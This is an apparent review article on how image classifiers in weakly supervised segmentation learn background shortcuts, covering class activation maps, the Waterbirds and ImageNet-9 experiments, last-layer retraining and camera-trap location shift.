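# Background shortcuts in weakly supervised segmentation, and whether recombining features removes them

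## Segmentation from image labels and the shortcut problem

In weakly supervised semantic segmentation (WSSS), a model learns to assign a class to every pixel of an image from labels less detailed than full outlines. The most widely studied form uses only a list of the classes in each image, such as "boat, person", without their locations. Most methods train an image classifier on these lists, find the positions that contribute most to its decision, and treat them as a first guess at the object's shape. The guess goes wrong when the classifier relies on the surroundings. Boats mostly appear on water, so the classifier treats water as evidence for "boat", and the outline of the boat includes part of the sea. One group of methods tries to break this association by training the classifier on artificial combinations of objects and backgrounds.

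### What a mask costs

Such weak labels are used because they are much faster to collect than full masks. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) estimated annotation times for Pascal VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with 20 object classes. An annotator needs about one second to decide whether a class is present, so labeling an image for all 20 classes takes about 20 seconds. A full mask takes 18.5 seconds to rule out the absent classes plus 79 seconds for each of the 2.8 objects in an average image, or 239.7 seconds in total. For the 10,582 images in the usual training set, image labels would take about 59 hours and full masks about 705.

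The 79-second figure comes from a larger collection, MS COCO. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports that outlining 1,000 objects took more than 22 worker hours. Class labels also take time and money. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports that when COCO's 82,783 training images were labelled again, workers took a median of 12.1 minutes per batch of 20, or about 36 seconds an image, and were paid $8,280 in total.

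Points and scribbles fall between class labels and full masks. Bearman and colleagues estimate that labeling a VOC image takes 22.1 seconds with one click on each class present, and 34.9 seconds with a freehand squiggle instead. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) combines points, scribbles and coarse outlines with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation model. If a click adds only two seconds and gives a location, annotation time alone is a weak reason to use only class labels. Availability is a stronger reason. Many public datasets already have class labels, and web searches supply more images with them, as *Anti-Adversarially Manipulated Attributions for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation and Object Localization* notes.

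### From classifier to segmentation network

Chen and Sun (2023), in *Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Image-Level Labels*, describe the usual two-stage pipeline. The first stage begins with a classifier that gives each class its own yes-or-no score, since an image may contain several classes. Its last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, coarse grids that record how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. The network averages each map over all positions, multiplies the averages by learned weights and adds them up to get the score for a class. Training adjusts the weights and the features until the scores match the labels, regardless of where in the image the evidence lies.

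The class activation map (CAM) recovers a location from the trained classifier. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, define it for class *c* at position (*x*, *y*) as

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map *k* at that position and $w_k^c$ is the weight of feature *k* for class *c*. The formula applies the classifier's own weights before the averaging instead of after it. The values of the map therefore add up to the class score (up to a constant factor, if the network averages rather than sums), and each value is the share that one position contributes.

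To turn the map into a mask, most methods set negative values to zero, divide by the largest value and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Positions above a threshold form the seed, the first rough object mask. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 20 per cent of the maximum, but they used it to produce bounding boxes rather than masks. Segmentation methods set their own thresholds, and Chen and Sun call the choice pivotal because it determines which pixels all later steps treat as part of the object.

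Refinement then turns the seed into a pseudo-mask. A conditional random field (CRF) moves the edges of the seed towards changes of colour. Other techniques, such as the widely used IRN, spread labels from confident pixels to similar neighbours. In the second stage, an ordinary segmentation network trains on the pseudo-masks as if a person had drawn them. Once trained, this network segments new images on its own. Single-stage methods train the classifier and the segmentation network together on shared features, but also use the classifier's maps as targets.

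### A twelve-cell aeroplane

An invented example shows how the background gets into the map. Suppose a photograph shows an aeroplane just above a grass runway, and the classifier's last layer has only twelve positions and two feature maps. The "body" feature is 10 at the nose, 8 at the wing, 1 at the tail and 0 elsewhere. The "sky" feature is 6 at each of the five positions of open sky and 0 elsewhere. The body feature has a weight of 1 for the aeroplane class. Each cell below shows the map value first for a classifier with a sky weight of 0, then for one with a sky weight of 0.5.

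| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sky: 0 / 3 | sky: 0 / 3 | sky: 0 / 3 | sky: 0 / 3 |
| nose: 10 / 10 | wing: 8 / 8 | tail: 1 / 1 | sky: 0 / 3 |
| grass: 0 / 0 | grass: 0 / 0 | grass: 0 / 0 | grass: 0 / 0 |

At the top left, for instance, the second classifier gives 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. The largest value is 10 in both maps, so a threshold of 20 per cent keeps every cell above 2. The seed consists of the nose and the wing when sky has no weight, and also includes all five sky cells when its weight is 0.5.

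The standard measure of such a mask is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of cells in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in at least one of them. The true aeroplane has three cells. The first seed covers two of them and nothing else, so its IoU is 2/3, or 67 per cent. The second also covers two but adds five cells of sky, so the union is eight cells and the IoU is 2/8, or 25 per cent. Background also counts as a class, and its IoU falls from 9/10 with the first seed to 4/10 with the second. The mean IoU (mIoU) over the two classes drops from 78.3 to 32.5 per cent.

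However, the second network classifies this picture better. Its map adds up to 34 instead of 19, so it predicts the correct label with more confidence, and 15 of the 34 points come from sky. With the same weights, an aeroplane in a windowless hangar scores 19, while a photograph of only sky, with twelve cells worth 3 each, scores 36.

### The two benchmarks

Nearly all the published scores come from two datasets. Pascal VOC 2012 has 20 object classes, including aeroplane, boat, cow, sheep and train, and one background class for everything else, such as sky, water, grass and rails. The image labels leave out everything in the background class. Researchers train on 10,582 images, an enlarged version of the original set, and use human-drawn masks only to score the results on 1,449 validation and 1,456 test images. The mIoU is the average over all 21 classes.

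The 2014 release of MS COCO has 80 object classes, 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images. Lin and colleagues wanted objects in everyday surroundings, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone returned mostly large, centred dogs. An average COCO image contains 3.5 classes and 7.7 objects. Only 10 per cent of its images show a single class, compared with more than 60 per cent in VOC. COCO is therefore the harder test, but because its scenes are natural, objects still appear alongside the things that usually accompany them.

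*Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports mIoU on VOC at successive steps of the pipeline. On the training images, IRN's seeds scored 49.5 per cent, rising to 54.3 after a CRF and 66.3 for the finished pseudo-masks. The segmentation network trained on those masks scored 63.5 on the validation images. Refinement therefore improved the average mask considerably, and the final network came close to the quality of its pseudo-masks.

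### Missing parts and spilled background

The toy seeds contain both of the faults for which CAMs are known. Neither seed includes the tail, because the map covers only the parts that most help to identify the class. A classifier that can recognise an aeroplane by its nose and wing gains little from the tail. This is partial coverage, and according to Chen and Sun most WSSS research has gone into curing it. The problem has lasted: *Region-CAM* (2025) still starts from the complaint that seeds from activation maps leave out too much of the object. The five cells of sky are the other fault, spill into the background, and this is the one that concerns the methods discussed from here on. (Some accounts add inaccurate edges as a separate fault.)

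Precision and recall help to distinguish the two faults. Recall is the share of the true object that the mask covers, and it falls when parts are missing. Precision is the share of the mask that lies on the object, and it falls when the mask spills beyond it. In the toy example, both seeds have a recall of 2/3, but precision drops from 100 per cent to about 29 per cent (2/7). Lee and colleagues report a recall of 72.7 per cent and a precision of 61.9 per cent for the IRN seeds. Real seeds evidently have both faults, although low precision can also come from blurred edges or from confusion between two labelled objects.

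Fixing one fault can make the other worse. Lowering the threshold would include the tail, which has a value of 1, but in the second map it would also include the sky, which has a value of 3. A threshold above 3 would exclude both. Lee and colleagues describe the same trade-off in published methods, where techniques that extend the marked region over more of the object also tend to include correlated background.

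In principle, refinement does not help much either, because it works from colour and position, and a patch of sky has uniform colour and clean edges. Zhang and Hsu (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization*, argue that refinement amplifies the error once the map has marked a co-occurring background. They studied industrial smoke, which nearly always appears with a chimney, and their classifier reached high accuracy while its maps often missed the smoke. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Literature Review on Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement*, likewise hold that processing the map afterwards cannot deal with spurious correlations, which are links between a cue and a label that hold in the dataset but do not define the class. The two papers share an author, so they count as roughly one opinion.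 The IRN figures show that refinement raises the average score considerably, but it could still make the results for particular images worse.

The amount of spill that remains in newer systems varies widely by class. *DiCLIP* (2026) reports a confusion ratio (lower is better) on VOC images that contain a single labelled class. ToCo, a 2023 method, averages 0.31, but scores 1.16 for boats and 0.62 for trains, whose masks one would expect to spill onto water and rails. Yet cows and sheep, the standard examples of animals on grass, score only 0.02 and 0.06, while bicycles, which have no such obvious background, score 0.96. So a strong link between object and background in the data does not by itself produce a bad mask.

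### Shortcuts, and images that expose them

The sky weight in the toy classifier is an example of a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their account, an overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on new data from the same distribution. A shortcut also works on that new data, so it passes ordinary tests, but it fails when the distribution changes. Fewer rules, including the intended one, keep working after such a change.

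Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training data equally well. Similarly, a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grassland can learn to rely on the grass, in which case it fails on a cow at the beach.

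Reliance on background is easier to detect in segmentation than in classification. A test image with a human-drawn mask can show that a classifier relies on sky even when the scene is ordinary and the label is correct, as with the fall to 25 per cent above. But validation images come from the same kind of collection as the training images, so a good mIoU is weak evidence that the model can segment aeroplanes in hangars.

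To study the failure directly, researchers sort images by whether the shortcut would give the right answer. A bias-aligned image shows an object with its usual background, and a bias-conflicting image shows it without that background. *Learning to Detour* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a boat on water as an example of the first and a boat with a railroad as an example of the second. Both terms predate their use in segmentation and apply to any bias, planted or natural. In experiments with artificial biases, such as digits whose colour usually indicates the digit, *Learning from Failure* (2020) reports that an ordinary model reached 100 per cent accuracy on bias-aligned samples and 50 per cent on bias-conflicting ones.

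The bias of VOC itself is harder to judge. Kwon and colleagues counted sky in 23 per cent of the aeroplane images, grass in 22 per cent of the sheep images and water in 18 per cent of the boat images. These shares look low, and they seem inconsistent with their remark that sheep almost always appear in a grass landscape. Perhaps the background annotations, which come from a separate dataset, Pascal Context, cover only some of the images. If so, the counts are lower bounds, and an image without a recorded background is not necessarily bias-conflicting.

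## Why classifiers learn the background: the Waterbirds experiments

The strength of the link between objects and backgrounds in VOC is uncertain because photographers, not researchers, chose the scenes. Studying the cause of the shortcut requires a dataset where that strength is known exactly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced one called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still lists it among four widely used benchmarks for spurious correlation. Waterbirds tests classification, not segmentation, so it bears on why a classifier gives weight to the background.

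### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues started with bird photographs that included species names and outlines. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

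The two labels and two backgrounds form four groups. The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (These sizes come from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, who list them against the groups in a different order. Only the order given here fits the 95 per cent split and the 56 waterbirds on land that Sagawa and colleagues report.)

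Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds by the usual method of minimising the average loss. It classified every training image correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, was 60.0 per cent. The average is still high because it weights each group by its share of the training set, which gives matched birds 95 per cent of the weight.

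### What a background-only rule earns

A rule that labels every image with water in the background "waterbird" and every image with land "landbird" is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0 per cent. It is wrong on all 240 images where the bird and background don't match, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Labelling every image "landbird" would score only 76.8 per cent, so the background is very useful to a network not yet trained on the task.

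A land background also predicts the type of bird better than a water background does. In the training set, 98 per cent of images with a land background show a landbird, but only 85 per cent of images with a water background show a waterbird, because landbirds are more common overall. A network that relies on the background should therefore be least accurate on waterbirds on land, and it usually is.

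A small invented example shows why training does not quickly correct the rule. Take 100 images, half of each kind of bird, of which 95 are matched and 5 mismatched. The classifier adds up two cues:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{background}} \, b + w_{\text{bird}} \, a$$

The background cue *b* is +1 for water and −1 for land. The bird cue *a* is +0.2 for a waterbird and −0.2 for a landbird. The bird cue is always correct, but it is small because telling birds apart is assumed to take finer detail than recognising water. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, and the loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

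Training changes each weight in proportion to a push. One image's push on a weight is the classifier's error on that image (one minus the probability of the correct label) times the size of the cue. The push is negative if the cue points to the wrong label. The table gives the average push over all 100 images, first with both weights at zero, then with the background weight at its best value of about 2.94 and the bird weight still at zero.

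| | Before training | Background learned |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct label, matched | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Probability of correct label, mismatched | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Loss per matched image | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Loss per mismatched image | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Average loss | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Push on background weight | 0.45 | 0 |
| Push on bird weight | 0.10 | 0.019 |

At the start, the gradient on the background weight is more than four times as large as the gradient on the bird weight, so the classifier learns the background first. This removes about 70 per cent of the average loss. The five mismatched images now have a very high loss, but the predictions for the other 95 are already nearly right, so the gradient on the bird weight has fallen to less than a fifth of its initial value.

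If training went on indefinitely, this two-weight classifier would come to rely on the bird, because only the bird cue fits all 100 images. A large network can also remove the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions. The network Sagawa and colleagues trained seems to have partly memorised them, since it classified all 56 training waterbirds on land correctly but got 40 per cent of new ones wrong.

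### Easy cues come first

The example depends on the background being the easier cue, and *Learning from Failure* tested whether it matters which cue is easier. In its coloured-digit dataset, 99 per cent of the training digits had their usual colour. A network trained on them to name the digit scored 50.3 per cent on a test set with evenly mixed colours, compared with 96.4 per cent after training on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, the same kind of bias barely lowered accuracy (99.97 per cent against 100). A second dataset, in which photographs of each object usually had one type of corruption, such as blur or noise, showed the same asymmetry. A correlation in the data therefore lowered accuracy substantially only when the unwanted cue was easier to learn than the intended one. This may partly explain why cows and sheep cause so little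 spill in the segmentation results above, although nobody has tested this.

The order of learning also matched the example. The loss on bias-aligned images fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned loss was almost zero. When the bias was harmless, the two losses followed nearly indistinguishable curves.

These experiments did not use Waterbirds, but Sagawa and colleagues report a comparable result on that dataset. After one pass through the training data, their network had an average test accuracy of 93.8 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7 per cent. A rule that used only the background would score 95.0 per cent on average and zero on the worst group. After 300 passes, the network's worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0 per cent.

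Early learning makes it possible to find the conflicting images without background labels. *Learning from Failure* trains two networks at once. The first uses a loss that favours images it already finds easy, which strengthens its bias. The second is meant to be free of the bias, and gives each training image the weight

$$W = \frac{L_{\text{biased}}}{L_{\text{biased}} + L_{\text{debiased}}}$$

where the two terms are the losses of the two networks on that image. In the bird example, suppose the biased network has learned the background and the other has learned nothing. A mismatched image then has a weight of 3.00/(3.00 + 0.69), or 0.81, and a matched one 0.07. The five mismatched images make up 38 per cent of the total weight instead of 5. With 99.5 per cent of the digits in their usual colour, the method raised accuracy on the mixed test set from 35.3 to 63.4 per cent. (A later method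 that swaps features between images also uses this head start to pick out the biased ones.)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the remedy that Sagawa and colleagues studied, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It requires a group label for every training image. In the example, the worst group is the mismatched birds, and the push on the bird weight becomes 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, ten times what ordinary training gives. The advantage shrinks if the network can fit every image, because then no group has any loss left to reduce. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9 per cent with ordinary settings and 86.0 per cent when training stopped after one pass through the data.

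### Retraining only the last layer

Both remedies change how the whole network trains. Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether that is necessary, or whether an ordinary network already learns enough to recognise the bird. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matched birds, then tested each network both with normal scenes and with the scene replaced by plain grey.

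The network trained with 95 per cent matched birds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on normal scenes and 93.7 per cent on grey backgrounds. A network trained with no mismatched birds scored only 38.4 per cent on normal scenes but 94 per cent on grey, close to the 94.7 per cent of a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds. So the networks could tell the birds apart when the background did not conflict with the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a class score on Waterbirds is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, as in the two-cue example.

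Worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of shortcuts, because unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower it without any spurious correlation. In one control, a network trained only on birds against grey could not have learned to link birds with scenery, yet it scored 75.2 per cent when tested on images with scenery. The better comparison for the 73.8 per cent is the network trained on evenly mixed scenes, which scored 91.9 per cent.

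If the network has usable bird features, the problem may be in the weights that combine them. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues froze the rest of the network and replaced the last layer, which turns features into class scores. They fitted the new layer on a small part of the validation set, with equal numbers of images from all four groups. This procedure, called deep feature reweighting, raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above the 91.4 per cent they list for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, as expected if the classifier stops using a cue that is right for 95 per cent of the images in that average.

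Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the procedure in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and reported the accuracy for each of the four groups. The table compares these accuracies, in per cent, with those of the background-only rule.

| Group | Training images | Background-only rule | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
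| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100 | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100 | 96.5 | 95.1 |

Both mismatched groups improve and both matched groups lose a little, which is what a smaller weight on the background would produce.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare the features that different training methods produce. Retraining the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 68.8 to 91.1 per cent, while group DRO's went from 90.6 to 90. Group DRO therefore lost its lead, which should have survived if it came from better bird features. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method they tried kept an advantage of more than one or two points. They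 concluded that such methods mostly improve how the network weights its features, not the features themselves.

(The score for ordinary training varies from 60.0 to 74.9 per cent across these papers, although all of them start from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Comparisons within a paper are safer than comparisons between papers.)

### When the object features are missing or mixed

The conclusion depends heavily on that earlier training. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on the Waterbirds training images, fitted only a last layer on the balanced validation images, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2 per cent. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this to 92.9. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same bird species, accuracy was 94 without the Waterbirds training and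 94.3 with it. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive. Waterbirds therefore gives little evidence that a network learns good object features from biased data. It mainly shows that a network can keep the features it already had, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using it as the main test of feature learning.

In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) deliberately started from random weights. On Waterbirds, their smaller network scored 67.4 per cent on mismatched birds after ordinary training and 73.3 per cent after they retrained the last layer. That gain of about six points compares with 18 in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. Even group DRO reached only 76.7 per cent.

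A network trained from random weights can still learn the harder cue. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without ImageNet pretraining on "Dominoes", images with a simple digit in the top half and the object to be classified in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Retraining the last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than the digits above them. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, retraining recovered high accuracy for all three kinds of image.

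A network can also learn the object but store it in the same features as the background. Chew and Wang trace this to the averaging step just before the last layer, which also precedes the class score in the CAM pipeline. Suppose a feature averages 6 over an image, with 4 coming from positions on the bird and 2 from the water. The last layer receives only the 6, so halving the feature's weight to reduce the water's contribution also halves the bird's.

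To measure the mixing, they replaced one part of a Dominoes image with the same part of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The object's share of the effect is

$$\frac{E_{\text{object}}}{E_{\text{object}} + E_{\text{spurious}}}$$

averaged over images, where each *E* is the change caused by replacing that part. The share was 69.9 per cent after ordinary training and 81.6 after retraining of the last layer. Retraining the final convolutional layer too brought it to 85.7. When they replaced the plain average with a learned one that gives some positions more weight than others, it reached 95.2, about the same as in a network trained without the correlation (95.6). Individual feature maps responded to both halves of the image, but at any single position the response usually came from only one of them.

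That last result is encouraging for segmentation, because a CAM uses the feature maps before they are averaged. If water and boat activate separate features, lowering the weight of the water feature removes the water from the map, as setting the sky weight to zero did for the aeroplane. If a single feature responds to both, lowering its weight enough to remove the water also removes the boat.

Le and colleagues saw both cases in activation maps of skin photographs. In their data, nearly half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones showed a coloured patch on the skin. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant images without a patch, the worst group, from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent. In some images the map moved from the patch to the lesion. In others it still marked part of the patch, and the researchers found features that responded to the lesion only when there was no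 patch, and otherwise to the patch. They show only a few images and warn that the maps may be inaccurate. Still, their examples suggest that a classifier can pass a test of worst-group accuracy and produce a poor seed.

A method that alters features near the classifier's output, such as one that joins the object features of one image to the background features of another, can teach the last layer to stop relying on the background. It may do so with little computation if the network already has separate object features. *HSFM* (2026) works from the same premise, leaving the network frozen and adjusting the feature vectors of training images until a classifier trained on them makes fewer errors on a set of hard examples. But recombination cannot restore an object feature that the network never learned. If a supposed object vector also contains background, the new combination carries over the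 old background, so the network needs a further training step to separate the two.

### Where the balanced images come from

Deep feature reweighting also needs images in which the correlation is broken, and labels that identify them. Waterbirds was designed to include both. Sagawa and colleagues stress that they could balance its validation set only because they generated the images themselves, and that a validation set drawn from ordinary data would be as skewed as the training set. Class lists like those of VOC and COCO do not record the background.

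Some results seemed to show that balance is unnecessary. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer on a held-out part of the training data can substantially improve worst-group accuracy. Its best method nearly matched deep feature reweighting while using no group labels and fewer than 3 per cent of the held-out class labels.

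To find the reason, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of mismatched to matched images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and for the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when they were less balanced. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of a retrained layer had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. The methods that appeared to work without group labels in fact balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to images that the first classifier got wrong, much as *Learning from Failure* does.

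Reweighting of this kind can therefore work without group labels if something else identifies the mismatched images, but it cannot work if the data contain none. In one version of Waterbirds, every training bird is on its usual background, and ordinary training scored the 38.4 per cent given above. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.0 per cent on such a version, compared with 85.6 on the standard one. Its method tries to separate object and background features using broader categories that contain the classes. A classifier can therefore sometimes do well without any mismatched training images, although these birds are also pasted onto scenes and belong to only two classes.

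## How accuracy falls when the background changes

Waterbirds has only two classes, and its designers set the link between bird and background themselves. To measure how much classifiers rely on the background in more varied photographs, researchers have moved objects from many classes onto other backgrounds, or tested classifiers on photographs of places that were not in the training set. Accuracy falls in nearly all of these experiments, but part of the fall usually has another cause, such as rough edges around a pasted object.

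### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. An automatic method separated each object from its background, and the researchers removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand.

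They then made several altered versions of the images. Some keep only the background, with the object's bounding box painted black or filled with strips copied from the surroundings. One keeps only the object, on a black background. Three others paste the object onto the background of another image, which comes from the same class (Mixed-Same), a random class (Mixed-Rand), or always the next class in a fixed list (Mixed-Next).

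Networks trained only on backgrounds classified roughly 40 to 50 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the class, but this result does not show how much an ordinary network uses it. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on images with same-class backgrounds and images with random backgrounds. Both sets of images have pasting artefacts, so the difference in accuracy mainly reflects the class of the background.

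A ResNet-50 trained on a larger version of the dataset scored 96.3 per cent on ordinary images, 89.9 when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, and 75.6 when they were pasted onto random backgrounds. Pasting alone lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and losing the matching background lowered it by another 14. Networks trained on the full ImageNet had a smaller gap between the two pasted versions, of 6 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training images explained much of this difference.

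For 87.5 per cent of the objects, a search found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This figure depends on how many backgrounds the search can try. If each background misled a network on just 1 object in 100, independently of the others, 200 backgrounds would together mislead it on 87 per cent of objects. The results for single backgrounds are more informative. The most misleading insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52 per cent of the objects that were not insects, while most insect backgrounds had far less effect.

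### Training on random backgrounds

An obvious remedy is to train on images whose backgrounds are unrelated to the class, as Xiao and colleagues did with Mixed-Rand. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three networks trained on versions of ImageNet-9.

| Test images | Trained on ordinary images | Trained on same-class backgrounds | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.95 | 75.01 | 73.23 |
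| Same-class background | 73.80 | 74.40 | 71.33 |
| Random background | 53.58 | 51.36 | 71.53 |
| Next class's background | 48.77 | 45.41 | 71.09 |
| Object on black | 63.23 | 61.65 | 74.89 |
| Background only, object's box filled with strips | 40.54 | 41.58 | 14.62 |

Training on random backgrounds closed the 20-point accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds. Accuracy on backgrounds alone dropped almost to chance. In the two examples that Xiao and colleagues show, the pixels that most affected the prediction also lay more on the object after this training, as a better seed would require.

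The cost was 12.7 points on ordinary images. It is tempting to read this as the value of the background information that the network no longer uses, but the middle column suggests otherwise. The network trained on same-class backgrounds could still use them, and did, yet it scored only 1.8 points more on ordinary images than the network trained on random ones. Most of the cost therefore seems to come from training on imperfect composites. (Same-class pasting also breaks finer links, for instance between a breed of dog and the places where people photograph it, so the comparison is not exact.)

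Later work suggests that this loss of accuracy is avoidable. *ForAug* (2025), which also recombines objects and backgrounds, reports that training on a mix of composites and original images gave accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than training on composites alone. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) changed backgrounds while training networks without class labels, and accuracy rose both on a new test set collected to resemble ImageNet's and on one with unusual scenes.

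### Cameras at new locations

Pasted images always leave some doubt about artefacts. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, avoided pasting by using photos from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals. Each camera records much the same background in every photo. The researchers trained a classifier on photos of 15 kinds of animal from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on photos taken on other days at those locations and on photos from nine new locations.

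On whole images, the error rate was 19.1 per cent at the familiar locations and 41.0 per cent at the new ones. When the classifier received only a box around the animal, the rates were 8.1 and 19.6 per cent. Cropping therefore roughly halved the increase in percentage points, but the error rate still more than doubled at the new locations. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. Using all the training images from each location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent.

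A new location also brings different lighting and sometimes a different type of camera, and a box still includes some vegetation. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of everything that changes with location, including the background.

Detecting the animals was less sensitive to location than identifying their species. A detector that only had to draw a box around each animal had an average precision of 77.1 per cent at familiar locations and 70.2 per cent at new ones. Camera traps take short bursts of pictures, and when Beery and colleagues used the most confident detection in each burst, the scores were 84.8 and 84.1 per cent. The follow-up *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) built on this difference by combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small number of labels from the new region. The original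 images are still used to test the effect of changes in region, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

### Measurements on newer classifiers

The networks in these experiments are now old. Bersch, Tran and Roig (*How Far Is Too Far?*, 2026) tested 35 models, from ResNet-50 to later convolutional networks and transformers, on objects pasted into 1,137 scenes. They ranked backgrounds by the distance between the pasted object's class and the class of the scene's original object, rather than dividing them into matching and mismatched. Two classes count as close if ten trained classifiers give them similar weights in the last layer. In a scene that originally contained a hen, for example, another bird is close and a television is far.

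Accuracy fell steadily with distance in every model, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant objects. CLIP, which learns from images and captions, showed the same trend. Distances taken from a dictionary of word meanings gave different curves, so the result depends on how distance is measured. In a minority of scenes, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene.

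Six representative models still named the object in 13.3 per cent of scenes after it had been removed and the gap filled in. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would succeed in 0.1 per cent, so the models still rely on the background. These figures cannot be used to tell whether that reliance has grown or shrunk since 2020, because they are not comparable with those for ImageNet-9, which has nine classes.

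Bersch and colleagues also examined which class each image patch supported in one transformer. In some errors, the final prediction was wrong even though many patches supported the correct object. A method that uses the patches to locate objects might still find the object in such an image. But most of the additional errors at greater distances came from images where few patches supported the correct object.

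The drop in accuracy also varies widely around the average from class to class. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object from COCO onto eight kinds of background and compared accuracy with that for the same objects on plain grey. Accuracy for aeroplanes fell by 51 points on buildings and 44 on grass, but only 4 on clouds. For trucks, it fell by 21 points on the sea. It never fell by more than about 2 points for dogs or 4 points for trains, but none of the eight backgrounds was a railway, so the experiment did not test the effect of rails.

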